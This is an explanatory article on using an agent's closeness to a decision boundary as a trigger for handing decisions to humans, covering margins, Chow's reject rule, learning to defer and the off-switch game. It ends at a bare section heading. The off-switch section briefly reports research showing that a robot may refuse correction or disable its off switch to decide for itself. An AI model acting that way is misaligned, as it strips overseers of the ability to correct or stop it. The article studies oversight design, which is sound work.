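# Using closeness to a decision boundary as a trigger for handing control to humans

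## Decision boundaries, margins and handovers

An artificial agent is near a decision boundary when a small change in its situation, or in its estimates, would make it choose a different action. Designers of robots, automated vehicles and software agents sometimes use that closeness as a cue for the machine to stop and pass the decision to a person. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) describes an early version, J. A. Clouse's 1996 "Ask For Help" framework, in which a learning agent requested advice from other agents whenever it rated all its available actions about equally.

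Handing near-ties to humans is appealing because human attention is scarce and near-ties seem like a natural place to use it. Whether they are depends a good deal on what "close" means. The word has at least three meanings, and a case can be close in one sense but not in another.

### An agent and its boundary

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents built on language models more narrowly, as AI systems with tools that let them take actions such as running code or sending messages. Under both definitions, an agent has a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on the current situation (the "state").

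Suppose a delivery robot at a kerb can either cross the road or wait. Its state is a few measurements, such as the distance and speed of the nearest car. Its policy turns those measurements into probabilities, 0.52 for crossing and 0.48 for waiting, and the robot chooses the more probable action, so it crosses. The margin, which is the probability of the best option minus that of the second best, is 0.04. If the car were slightly nearer, waiting would become more probable and the robot would wait.

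Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, formalises this picture. A policy $\pi$ divides the states into regions, one per action, with $R_a = \{s : \pi(s) = a\}$ for action $a$. The decision boundary between two actions is the set of states that touch both regions (formally, the intersection of their closures). If the robot measured only the distance to the car, the boundary would be a single point, say 40 metres. If it also measured speed, the boundary would be a curve, and with more measurements it would be a surface. Pokou's theory concerns optimal policies, but the definitions apply to any policy that picks one action per state.

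### Three meanings of "close"

The gap in probability is the easiest of the three to measure, because the agent has usually computed it already, but it leaves out the stakes. Suppose the robot's 0.52 is the probability that crossing is the right choice, a wrong crossing is as bad as a 1,000-second delay, and a needless wait is as bad as a 20-second one. Crossing then has an expected loss of 0.48 × 1,000 = 480 seconds, and waiting has one of 0.52 × 20 = 10.4 seconds. Waiting is clearly better, by about 470 seconds, even though the options are almost level in probability.

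The reverse also happens. If a post stands in the middle of a wide, empty pavement, passing it on the left is as good as passing it on the right. But if every human driver in the training data happened to go left, the policy may give "left" a probability of 0.98.

For agents that score actions by expected future reward, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, define the action gap as the absolute difference between the values of two actions in a given state. When the gap is small, the agent is more likely to confuse the two actions but loses less by doing so. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) states that an error of size $\Lambda$ in the scores can change the chosen action only where the action gap is at most $2\Lambda$, because one score may be too high by $\Lambda$ while the other is too low by the same amount.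 If the robot's scores are never off by more than 5 seconds, its choice can change only where the gap is 10 seconds or less, and the resulting mistake wastes at most 10 seconds.

A near-tie in value is by itself a fairly weak reason to interrupt anyone if the value estimates are accurate, but poor estimates remove that reassurance. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) places the main difficulty in the intermediate case, where the gap in value is about as large as the noise in the estimates and neither is small.

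The remaining meaning of "close" is how far the situation would have to change before the agent chose differently. For a given output, this distance depends on how steeply the policy's output changes with the situation. The output can be measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one action's probability divided by the other's, so that probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 give 0.08. If a policy's log-odds rise by 0.008 for each metre between robot and car, it gives the preferred action a probability of 0.52 when the car is 10 metres from the boundary. If they rise by 20 per metre, it gives 0.98 when the car is only 20 centimetres from the boundary. A range sensor error of half a metre could therefore reverse the second choice but not the first, even though the policy is more confident in the second.

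The distance to a boundary also depends on direction. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that, for image classifiers, the boundary lies close to a typical image in a few directions and further away in most. The robot's choice might stay the same through any change in the weather but switch with a tiny change in the car's estimated speed. Measuring distance therefore requires first deciding which changes count.

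In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested whether an easily computed measure, the logit margin, can substitute for an image's exact distance to the decision boundary, which is intractable to compute for image classifiers. The logit margin is the gap between a network's two highest raw scores. They estimated the distance for 10,000 test images with an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the classification, then compared the ranking by distance with the ranking by logit margin. All the networks had been trained to resist such attacks, and for most of them the two rankings agreed strongly, with correlations up to 0.86. Two networks were clear exceptions. The team also proved that a cut-off on the logit margin can separate fragile cases from robust ones perfectly, at every level of fragility, if and only if the two rankings coincide.

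That is encouraging for networks hardened against attack, but much less so for ordinary ones. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that in a network with no resistance to attack, every input lies near the boundary, so an engineer may learn little from the distance about which cases need care.

*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) measured distance to the boundary in a vision model's internal features, where the average was 5, and found that any input at least 5.07 away was guaranteed a confidence of 90% or more. Inputs with high confidence could still be closer than that. The nearest alternative also may not be the one with the second-highest probability. If the robot could also turn back, and that option had a probability of only 0.08, a small change in the scene might still switch its decision to turning back first, and the margin between crossing and waiting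 would not reflect this.

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, complains that writers use "margin" interchangeably for gaps between outputs and for distances to the boundary. It is clearer to keep "margin" for the gap between options, in probability, score or value, and to use "distance" for how much the situation would have to change before the chosen action did. A flip test probes that distance directly by changing the situation slightly and checking whether the chosen action changes.

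### Ambiguous and unfamiliar states

A small margin does not indicate its cause. Chernova and Veloso distinguish two kinds of state in which a learning agent needs help. In an ambiguous state, the agent has seen similar situations before, but two or more actions look almost equally right, perhaps because its teachers acted differently there. An unfamiliar state differs significantly from all the training examples.

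For the robot, a medium-sized gap in traffic at dusk is ambiguous if half of its human teachers crossed and half waited, so the margin ought to be small. A flooded road is unfamiliar, and the margin there could take any value, since the policy may treat smooth water as smooth tarmac and give crossing a score of 0.97. Chernova and Veloso describe a geometric case in which the training examples form a ring around an empty region. Many classifiers are then most confident in the empty centre, where they have no data. Their remedy was to also test how far the current state lies from the nearest training example, rather than testing confidence alone.

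Ambiguity can also be harmless. When an obstacle blocks the path and both sides are free, human teachers pick a side arbitrarily, and their inconsistent choices keep a learning agent's confidence low in that situation. If the agent requests help whenever its confidence is low, it will keep asking about a choice that does not matter.

Unfamiliar and ambiguous states do not match the standard division of uncertainty once an agent can ask questions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, summarise that division: epistemic uncertainty comes from something the model does not know and can be reduced with more information, while aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data and cannot be reduced. If the match held, one might send unfamiliar states to a person and let the agent choose at random in ambiguous ones. But asking for information can also resolve ambiguity. For example, "Leave it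 at the side door" is ambiguous for a house with two side doors, and although no amount of training on past deliveries would settle which door is meant, one question to the customer would.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a sharper version of the point. In Young's construction, a hidden coin toss determines the correct answer in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where the coin has no influence. A million more examples from the training region would not reduce the uncertainty, but a single observation from the region where the coin matters would remove it. Young divides uncertainty into a part that nothing removes, a part that more of the same data removes, and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove. A person who answers an agent's question often supplies this last kind of data.

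The two standard kinds of uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. With correlations this high, an engineer can hardly use the estimates to tell which kind is present. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the division altogether with a measure of uncertainty derived from the decision at hand and the consequences of getting it wrong.

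When deciding whether to hand over control, it is probably more useful to consider whether the person has something the agent lacks than how close the agent is to a decision boundary. A supervisor who can see past a parked van has information the agent doesn't. A supervisor looking at the same blurred camera image as the agent has, at best, better judgement about it, and even that doesn't help when two routes are equally good.

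### What a handover looks like

A handover is any transfer of a decision to a person, even if that person doesn't take over the driving. The robot could ask a question ("which door?"), or propose crossing and wait for approval. It could give a remote operator full control until it reaches the far pavement. It could also stop somewhere safe and wait for someone to respond, which works on the kerb but very badly in the middle of the road.

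These forms correspond loosely to the roles that Feng and colleagues give an agent's user. A "collaborator" can take over the agent's work at any time, whereas a "consultant" gives feedback and direction and may have no means of taking control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the same scale and describes an "approver" as needed only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone. Some robots do not hand over control completely. *BlenDAgger* (2026) mixes the person's corrections with the policy's actions, so both control the robot at the same time.

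Many handovers happen for reasons other than closeness to a decision boundary. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Clarifying a vague request accounted for 13%, and seeking approval for 11%. A further 12% of stops were to request missing passwords or access, which an agent needs however clear its preferences are. The 35% is an upper limit on stops caused by a near-tie between approaches, since an agent can offer a choice while strongly favouring one option.

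### Who starts it

Either the person or the machine can start a handover. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) left it to the person. A human driver watched a learning policy drive a real car among simulated obstacles, took over by turning the wheel, and gave control back by pressing a button. Kelly and colleagues argue that people teach better with uninterrupted stretches of control, and that switching back and forth can make them over-correct, as pilots do when they fight an aircraft's own control system.

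The drawback is that somebody must watch all the time. Kelly and colleagues concede that their method does not suit settings where the person cannot quickly recognise and react to danger. When Chernova and Veloso tried teaching a simulated car through human corrections alone, they had to slow the simulator from five frames a second to two so that the teacher could make accurate corrections. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) treats constant monitoring as a heavy addition to supervisor burden, the human time that handovers use, and has the robot request help instead.

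If the machine requests help when it needs it, the person is free to do other work, but safety then depends entirely on the machine's ability to recognise its own difficulties. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found a mismatch, in a driving simulator, between an agent's uncertainty estimates and the moments when people chose to step in. An agent that is confident but wrong sends no request, so only a person who happens to be watching can catch the error.

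Most deployed systems can stop to ask the user and also let the user interrupt. Anthropic found that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users also let it run without step-by-step approval far more often. The experienced users had moved from checking every action to stepping in when something looked wrong.

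### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is the rule that starts a machine's request for human help. It needs a score, such as the margin, a threshold at which the score sets off a request, a form of handover, and a person who answers. Suppose the delivery robot's threshold is a margin of 0.10. At 0.04 the trigger fires, the robot stays on the kerb, and an operator receives a camera image with two buttons. Raising the threshold to 0.30 would raise the request rate, which is the share of decisions on which the robot asks for a person. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that in one such system the thresholds control how often people intervene, while the system's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the scores.

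In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) give equal weight to the score that triggers a handover, who has the authority and expertise to answer, whether that person approves, corrects or merely monitors, and which channel carries the request. Engineers tend to concentrate on the score, but an urgent approval request protects nobody while it sits in an email inbox.

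A system that uses this trigger also needs a rule for what to do until the human answers. Chernova and Veloso's agent pauses when it asks its teacher what to do, assuming that its surroundings allow a pause, and keeps sensing while it waits. If the teacher responds, the agent carries out the teacher's action. If the scene changes first and the agent's confidence rises above the threshold, it resumes by itself.

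## When a close decision is worth a person's time

It is worth asking a person when the average benefit of their answer outweighs the time and effort of asking. Closeness to a decision boundary affects that benefit, but so do the harm a mistake would cause and the person's reliability, and these two often matter more.

### Chow's rule

In the simplest case the agent has two options and exactly one is right. The agent gives its preferred option a probability $p$ of being right, and for now assume that such probabilities are accurate. Let a mistake cost 1 unit and a question cost $c$, and let the person choose wrongly with probability $h$. If the agent acts alone, its average loss is $1-p$. If it asks and does what the person says, it pays $c$ for certain and loses another $h$ on average. It should therefore ask when

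$$1-p > c+h.$$

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) sets out this rule, without the $h$, for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

Suppose asking a question is a tenth as bad as making a mistake ($c = 0.1$) and the person is wrong one time in twenty ($h = 0.05$). The agent should then ask whenever $p$ is below 0.85. At $p = 0.85$ the other option has a probability of 0.15, so the margin is 0.70, which is far from a tie. In general, with two options, the agent should ask whenever the margin is below $1-2(c+h)$. A trigger on the margin is therefore the best rule in this simple case, as long as the threshold is calculated from $c$ and $h$. The delivery robot's threshold of 0.10 would be right only if $c+h$ were 0.45, for instance because asking was nearly half as bad as the mistake it might prevent.

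The agent doesn't need a precise probability for every decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$ with no human error. In that case, an agent that has established that $p$ is above 0.8 can act without working out whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

Now let a mistake carry a loss of $L$ instead of 1. The expected loss is $L(1-p)$ from acting and $c+Lh$ from asking, so the agent should ask when $1-p > c/L+h$. With $L = 10$ and the other numbers unchanged, it should ask when $p$ is below 0.94, which corresponds to a margin below 0.88. However large $L$ is, the agent should never ask when $p$ is above 0.95, because the person is wrong 5% of the time. If $L$ is below about 0.22, the agent should not ask even on an exact tie.

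One of the two possible mistakes may also be worse than the other. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, states Chow's rule for any measure of loss. Under this rule, the agent declines to decide when the expected loss of its choice reaches the loss from declining. This minimizes the total loss because each situation adds its own amount to the total, and the agent takes the option with the lower expected loss in each.

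At the kerb, the robot's best choice was to wait, with an expected loss of 10.4 seconds. Even an infallible operator can't save more than that on average, so an operator who takes 15 seconds to answer is not worth calling, although the probabilities are almost equal.

The cost of asking can also depend on the situation $x$, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as $c(x)$. For example, this cost is higher while the robot is blocking a cycle lane.

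Human error is harder to reduce to one number. *CAPTURE* (2026) studies assistants that must decide whether an apparent change in a user's preferences is genuine or planted by an attacker. It proves the rule with human error included, but the proof assumes that the person is equally likely to err whichever option is right. An operator who approves every proposal violates this assumption. That operator is right exactly as often as the agent, so each question adds the cost $c$ without changing the decision.

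### What an answer is worth

Chow's rule in its basic form classifies decisions as right or wrong, but many choices are better or worse by degrees. Let $D$ be the value of option A minus the value of option B. The agent doesn't know $D$, but its belief about $D$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

Without help, the agent picks A if $\mu$ is positive and B otherwise. Compared with always picking B, it gains $\max(\mu, 0)$ on average. A perfect adviser would pick A exactly when $D$ is positive, for an average gain of $E[\max(D,0)]$, which for a normal distribution equals $\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$. Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. The difference between the two gains is the value of asking:

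$$V = \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - |\mu|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose the delivery robot measures value in minutes saved. It first chooses a side of the street. Neither side looks faster, and the true difference is probably a few seconds, so $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. Later it chooses between a canal path and the main road. The path looks 2 minutes faster, but it may be flooded or closed, so $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 4$.

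The first decision lies exactly on the boundary, yet a perfect answer would save only 0.04 minutes on average, a little over two seconds. In the second, the path is the clear favourite, with a 69% chance of being faster. In the other 31% of cases it is slower by about two and a half minutes on average, so a perfect answer would save an average of 0.79 minutes, or 47 seconds, across all cases. If asking a question takes 0.2 minutes, only the second is worth asking. The table adds the two other combinations of lead and spread.

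| Expected lead (μ) | Spread (σ) | Value of a perfect answer | Worth asking at a cost of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | No |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.00 | No |
| 0 | 4 | 1.60 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 0.79 | Yes |

Closeness does matter when the spread is fixed, because asking is most valuable at $\mu = 0$ and becomes less valuable as one option pulls ahead. But how close the options must be depends on the spread. If a question must save more than 0.2 minutes on average to be worthwhile, it is worth asking with a spread of 4 until one route leads by about 5 minutes, but never with a spread of 0.1. A single threshold on the margin in value therefore suits an agent only if the spread is similar across its decisions.

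In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this kind of calculation into agents based on language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then simulates the likely answers to a candidate question and re-estimates the probabilities after each one. The agent asks the question if the expected improvement in its final choice outweighs the burden of asking. The main comparison was with an agent that kept asking questions until its stated confidence passed a threshold.

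One of Dong and colleagues' tests mixed an animal-guessing game, worth 1 point for a correct answer, with medical diagnosis, worth 10. A confidence threshold ignores that difference in stakes. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best-tuned threshold. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. Dong and colleagues chose the penalties themselves, so the results don't measure how much of a burden a question is to a real user.

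A question is not worth asking if the answer could not change anything, however uncertain the agent is. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) specifies that a question has no positive information value if the answer changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor its authorisation, nor the value of its later actions. Including authorisation is useful because a customer-service agent may be certain that a refund is due and still need permission to pay it. Some questions are therefore necessary no matter how far a case is from the decision boundary.

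### The off-switch game

The same arithmetic underlies a well-known argument that a machine can have a reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to the human, which may be negative, and being off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know $U$.

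Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the human knows $U$ and chooses accordingly, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the harmful case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ are normal, the formula for $V$ above gives its gain from waiting, with the action as option A and being off as option B.

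The argument depends on the robot's uncertainty, because a robot certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and expects to lose by waiting for one who might err. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach the same conclusion in a version where the robot learns the human's preferences from earlier choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

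Most supervisors fall somewhere between the perfect human and the toddler. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. For a robot with normal beliefs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is how steeply the human's approval rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term rewards a human whose choices track what the action is worth. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the overruling were as random as lightning.

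Benavoli and colleagues model human error as normally distributed noise in the comparison of two options, so that people choose almost at random between options of similar value and reliably between very different ones. Adding noise with a spread of 3 minutes to the formula cuts the value of asking about the canal path from 0.79 to 0.49. With a spread of 8 minutes, the value falls to −0.13, so the robot does better by ignoring the operator. Noise removes a far larger share of the value of asking about a trivial tie. For the choice between two sides of the street, a spread of 3 minutes cuts the value from 0.04 to about 0.001.

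In this model, the second term vanishes at an exact tie ($\mu = 0$), so waiting is at least as good as acting however noisy the human is, provided that approval does not fall as the action's value rises. This is probably the best theoretical support for asking at the boundary, but it holds only if asking takes none of the person's time. Otherwise, whether asking is worthwhile depends again on the spread.

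The robot must also estimate its uncertainty accurately. An overconfident robot is hard to correct. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its estimate matched the true uncertainty. Inflating the estimate made the robot more likely to wait but, past a point, less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

A robot's mistakes about the human are just as dangerous. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts a reply in which the researcher Ryan Carey showed that a robot may refuse correction, even within this framework, if it is wrong about the human's rationality or values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that a robot with some other way to learn $U$ might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

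*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and a machine that each have information the other lacks. If the machine sees only a garbled version of what the human sees, it can always defer without doing worse. Otherwise, giving the human better information can make it optimal for the machine to defer less. So a supervisor's knowledge is not enough reason to ask if the supervisor would have to decide without information that only the machine has.

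### Handing over where the person does better

People, like machines, are better at some cases than others, but so far the human error rate $h$ has been constant. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a melanoma detector that performs badly on a form without pigment. A rule based on the model's confidence would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide them despite its low confidence. Where the doctor is especially skilled, the model should hand over more cases than its confidence alone would justify.

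Madras and colleagues propose learning to defer as an alternative to learning to reject. A system that learns to reject incurs a fixed penalty for each case it passes to a person. In learning to defer, the penalty is the loss from the person's actual decision in that case, so training favours passing over the cases that the person handles well. They prove that learning to reject is the special case in which the person's loss is the same every time.

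They tested the idea on data about criminal defendants, using a simulated decision-maker who had extra information but was less accurate overall than the model. To make the decision-maker unreliable on younger-than-average defendants, they reversed 30% of its decisions about them. The model trained to defer handed over more cases involving older defendants and fewer involving younger ones. The best combined systems outperformed both the model and the decision-maker alone, so replacing the decision-maker entirely would have discarded useful information.

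Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the corresponding rule. When questions are free, the agent should defer if the person is at least as likely to be right as the agent's best option. With a cost for asking, this becomes Chow's rule with both terms depending on the situation:

$$1-p(x) > c(x)+h(x).$$

Suppose asking an operator a question is as bad as a 0.02 chance of a wrong decision. At dusk the robot is 60% sure, and an operator looking at the same grainy picture would be right 58% of the time. The robot should decide alone, since its 0.40 chance of error is less than 0.02 for asking plus the operator's 0.42 chance of error. At a road closure the robot is 93% sure, but an operator with the council's list of closures would be right 99.5% of the time. The robot should ask, since 0.07 is more than 0.02 + 0.005. If the trigger used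 only the robot's own margin, any threshold that separated the two cases would wrongly make it ask at dusk and decide alone at the closure.

Estimating $h(x)$ requires records of human decisions. Mozannar and Sontag used a set of small photographs, each labelled by about fifty online workers. A simulated average worker was right 95.2% of the time overall, but 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. Their system handed over 48% of the images and reached an accuracy of 96.3%. A system that estimated the two parties' confidence separately and picked the higher handed over 21% and reached 95.1%. The extra requests raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if a request does less than about a twenty-third as much harm as a mistake. The experiment put no penalty on requests, so neither system was under pressure to limit them.

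Part of the advantage came from training the classifier and the handover rule together. A simple model trained to handle every case may do poorly on all of them, but it can specialise if a person handles some. In 200 trials on artificial data with two groups, one of which the person handled well, joint training beat separate confidence estimates by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

Dividing cases badly between a model and a person can also make decisions less fair. In a test on offensive language, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated person alone, but 0.45 for a system that divided the tweets between them by comparing their confidence.

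*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that can ask people or use other sources of support. It defines the value of support as the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output. It proves that the best way to limit how often an agent misses useful help, while making as few requests as possible, is to ask for support when this value exceeds a threshold. The agent's uncertainty alone isn't enough to decide when to ask, because the value of support also depends on the helper.

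In tests on three language models and four tasks, triggers based on the models' raw confidence were unstable. Some produced fewer requests for help than letting the model decide when to ask, and others produced many more. Scores trained on earlier requests to predict when help would be useful did better. At the same rate of missed help, scores learned from scratch produced fewer requests than the model's own decisions in all 12 model-task combinations, and scores that learned to correct the model's confidence did so in 11. Much of the help came from datasets and databases rather than live people, so the tests show more about identifying when help is useful than about working with a human supervisor.

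Later work on learning to defer covers teams, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers the choice among several experts. Another approach has the person and the machine work on each case together instead of choosing one of them to decide. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues have the person propose a list of plausible answers, and the machine then removes unlikely ones and adds likely ones the person missed. This can combine the knowledge of both, but it saves little of the person's attention, because they have to propose a list for every case.

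### Are near-ties harmless?

Asking a person to choose between two options wastes their time when the options are close in value and the agent has good reason to believe they are, because either will do. An example is whether to pass a post on the left or the right. The noisy-human calculation gives another reason not to ask, since people can barely distinguish options of nearly equal value either.

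But two options can look equally good to the agent when one is in fact better. Suppose that at the house with two side doors, leaving the parcel at the wrong one means a 30-minute return trip. If the robot thinks each door is equally likely to be right, the two options have the same expected value, but one is actually 30 minutes worse. Asking the customer which door is right saves 15 minutes on average. In the terms used above, $\mu$ is zero but the spread is 30 minutes.

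The objection therefore works against a trigger that uses only the margin, but not against one that also accounts for stakes and uncertainty. ThriftyDAgger, for example, adds a separate estimate of the risk of failure. Accounting for uncertainty is hard in practice because an agent may be able to calculate its margin precisely but barely able to estimate how uncertain that margin is.

Options that seem tied may instead be what Benavoli and colleagues call incomparable, which can happen when a person has several aims and no fixed way to trade them off. For example, a route through a crowded market may be faster than a route around it but annoy pedestrians. A designer who combines speed and annoyance into one score may accidentally create a near-tie. If the person valued the routes equally, making one ten seconds faster would decide the choice. If the person still hesitates, the routes are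 incomparable, and the formula for $V$ no longer applies because there is no single difference $D$ for an adviser to know. There is still a case for asking the person, but it rests on whose priorities should count.

Asking a person about a close decision with little at stake can still be worthwhile if the answer can be reused. Knowing which side of the street is faster is worth 0.04 minutes on one delivery. If the same side stays faster and the robot remembers the answer, a question that takes 0.2 minutes will have saved more time than it took by the sixth delivery.

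## The gap between the two best options

The triggers that take the least computation use numbers the agent has already calculated to choose its action. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) timed several of them on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Extracting the probabilities added between 0.01 and 0.15 seconds to a step that took 0.36 to 0.75 seconds. Running the model several times on the same input, to see whether its answers varied, added between 1.1 and 2.9 seconds.

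### Four scores

Engineers commonly use four scores of this kind. The top probability is the probability of the preferred option, and the margin is its lead over the runner-up. Entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how widely the probability is spread over the options. With four options, it is 0 when one has all the probability and 1.39 when all four are equally likely. The largest raw score is the number a network gives its preferred option before it converts its scores into probabilities. A trigger fires when the entropy is high, or when one of the other three scores is low.

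With two options, the top probability, the margin and the entropy always rank states in the same order, so a trigger can use any of them if the threshold is set to match. With more options, they can rank states differently. Suppose the delivery robot comes to two junctions with four exits each. One is a fork, where two exits look plausible and the others are clearly wrong. The other is full of roadworks, which leave the robot with a weak favourite and three possible alternatives.

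| Score | Fork (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01) | Roadworks (0.45, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15) | Where a trigger fires sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | Roadworks |
| Margin | 0.02 | 0.25 | Fork |
| Entropy | 0.79 | 1.29 | Roadworks |

If all wrong turns are equally bad and the operator is equally reliable at both junctions, Chow's rule favours using the top probability to decide when to ask. The robot has a 0.50 chance of being wrong at the fork and a 0.55 chance at the roadworks, so asking helps slightly more at the roadworks. The best argument for using the margin is that near-ties are easy to ask about. At the fork, a message with two buttons covers 98% of the probability. At the roadworks, the two best exits cover only 65%, so about a third of the time neither button would be right and the operator would have to study the whole scene.

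The table leaves out the largest raw score because it can't be calculated from the probabilities. Most networks turn raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax formula, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which depends only on the differences between scores. Raw scores of 9.08 and 9.00 give probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, and so do raw scores of 1.08 and 1.00. The higher scores may mean that the network detected strong evidence for both options, and the lower scores that it detected little for either.

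*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses a measure of missing knowledge that keeps this information. It treats the raw scores of the top $K$ options as amounts of evidence and divides $K$ by the total evidence plus $K$. This gives 2/20.08, or 0.10, for the higher pair and 2/4.08, or 0.49, for the lower pair. A low raw score may therefore indicate an unfamiliar state, which the margin would miss. But this is only a rough sign, because raw scores have no natural scale and a network can produce high ones where it has no data.

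### Gaps in value

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, often estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts, used these estimates for the "Ask for Help" rule. As Amir, Kamar and colleagues, in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), formulate the rule, the agent asks for advice in state $s$ when

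$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a) < t,$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ and $t$ is the threshold. This is the gap between the best action and the worst, which equals the margin only when there are two actions. If three actions are worth 100, 99 and −500, the margin is 1 but Clouse's gap is 600, and the agent doesn't ask.

Unlike a gap in probability, Clouse's gap reflects how much worse a wrong choice would be, by the agent's own estimates. The rule ignores how uncertain those estimates are, but this does little harm when the agent is untrained. An agent that starts with every value at zero has a gap of zero everywhere, so it asks for help constantly, as it should. The rule suits a trained agent less well, because a small gap is then more likely to mean that the options really are about equally good.

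Amir and colleagues tested this in the video game Pac-Man, where a fully trained agent could give a learner a limited amount of advice. They compared Clouse's rule with its opposite, under which the learner asks when the gap is large because a mistake there would be serious. When the learner could get advice just by asking, the two rules sped up learning by similar amounts, and both beat learning without advice.

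The rules produced different results when a request only prompted the teacher to look at the state. The teacher then gave advice only if its own values showed a large gap and the learner was about to choose wrongly. With the large-gap rule, the learner scored about as well as one whose teacher watched continuously, and the teacher had to assess 64,711 states instead of 72,382. With Clouse's rule, the learner scored worse than one that asked at random half the time, and used more of the teacher's attention. Amir and colleagues explain that a small gap may reflect uncertainty, but may also mean that no available move would do much harm.

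*Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses a large gap to trigger advice. In one of its methods, an agent advises another only if the state is familiar to the adviser and the gap between the adviser's best and worst options exceeds a threshold.

Pac-Man probably makes the large-gap rule look better than it is, since one wrong turn beside a ghost ends the game. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty and unfamiliarity to be better triggers where the agent can easily undo its mistakes, as when a robot maps new territory. Their teacher was a program, and they measured how fast the learner improved rather than how many accidents a person prevented. Even so, the result is fairly direct evidence against using a small gap in value as the only trigger.

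### Confidence-Based Autonomy

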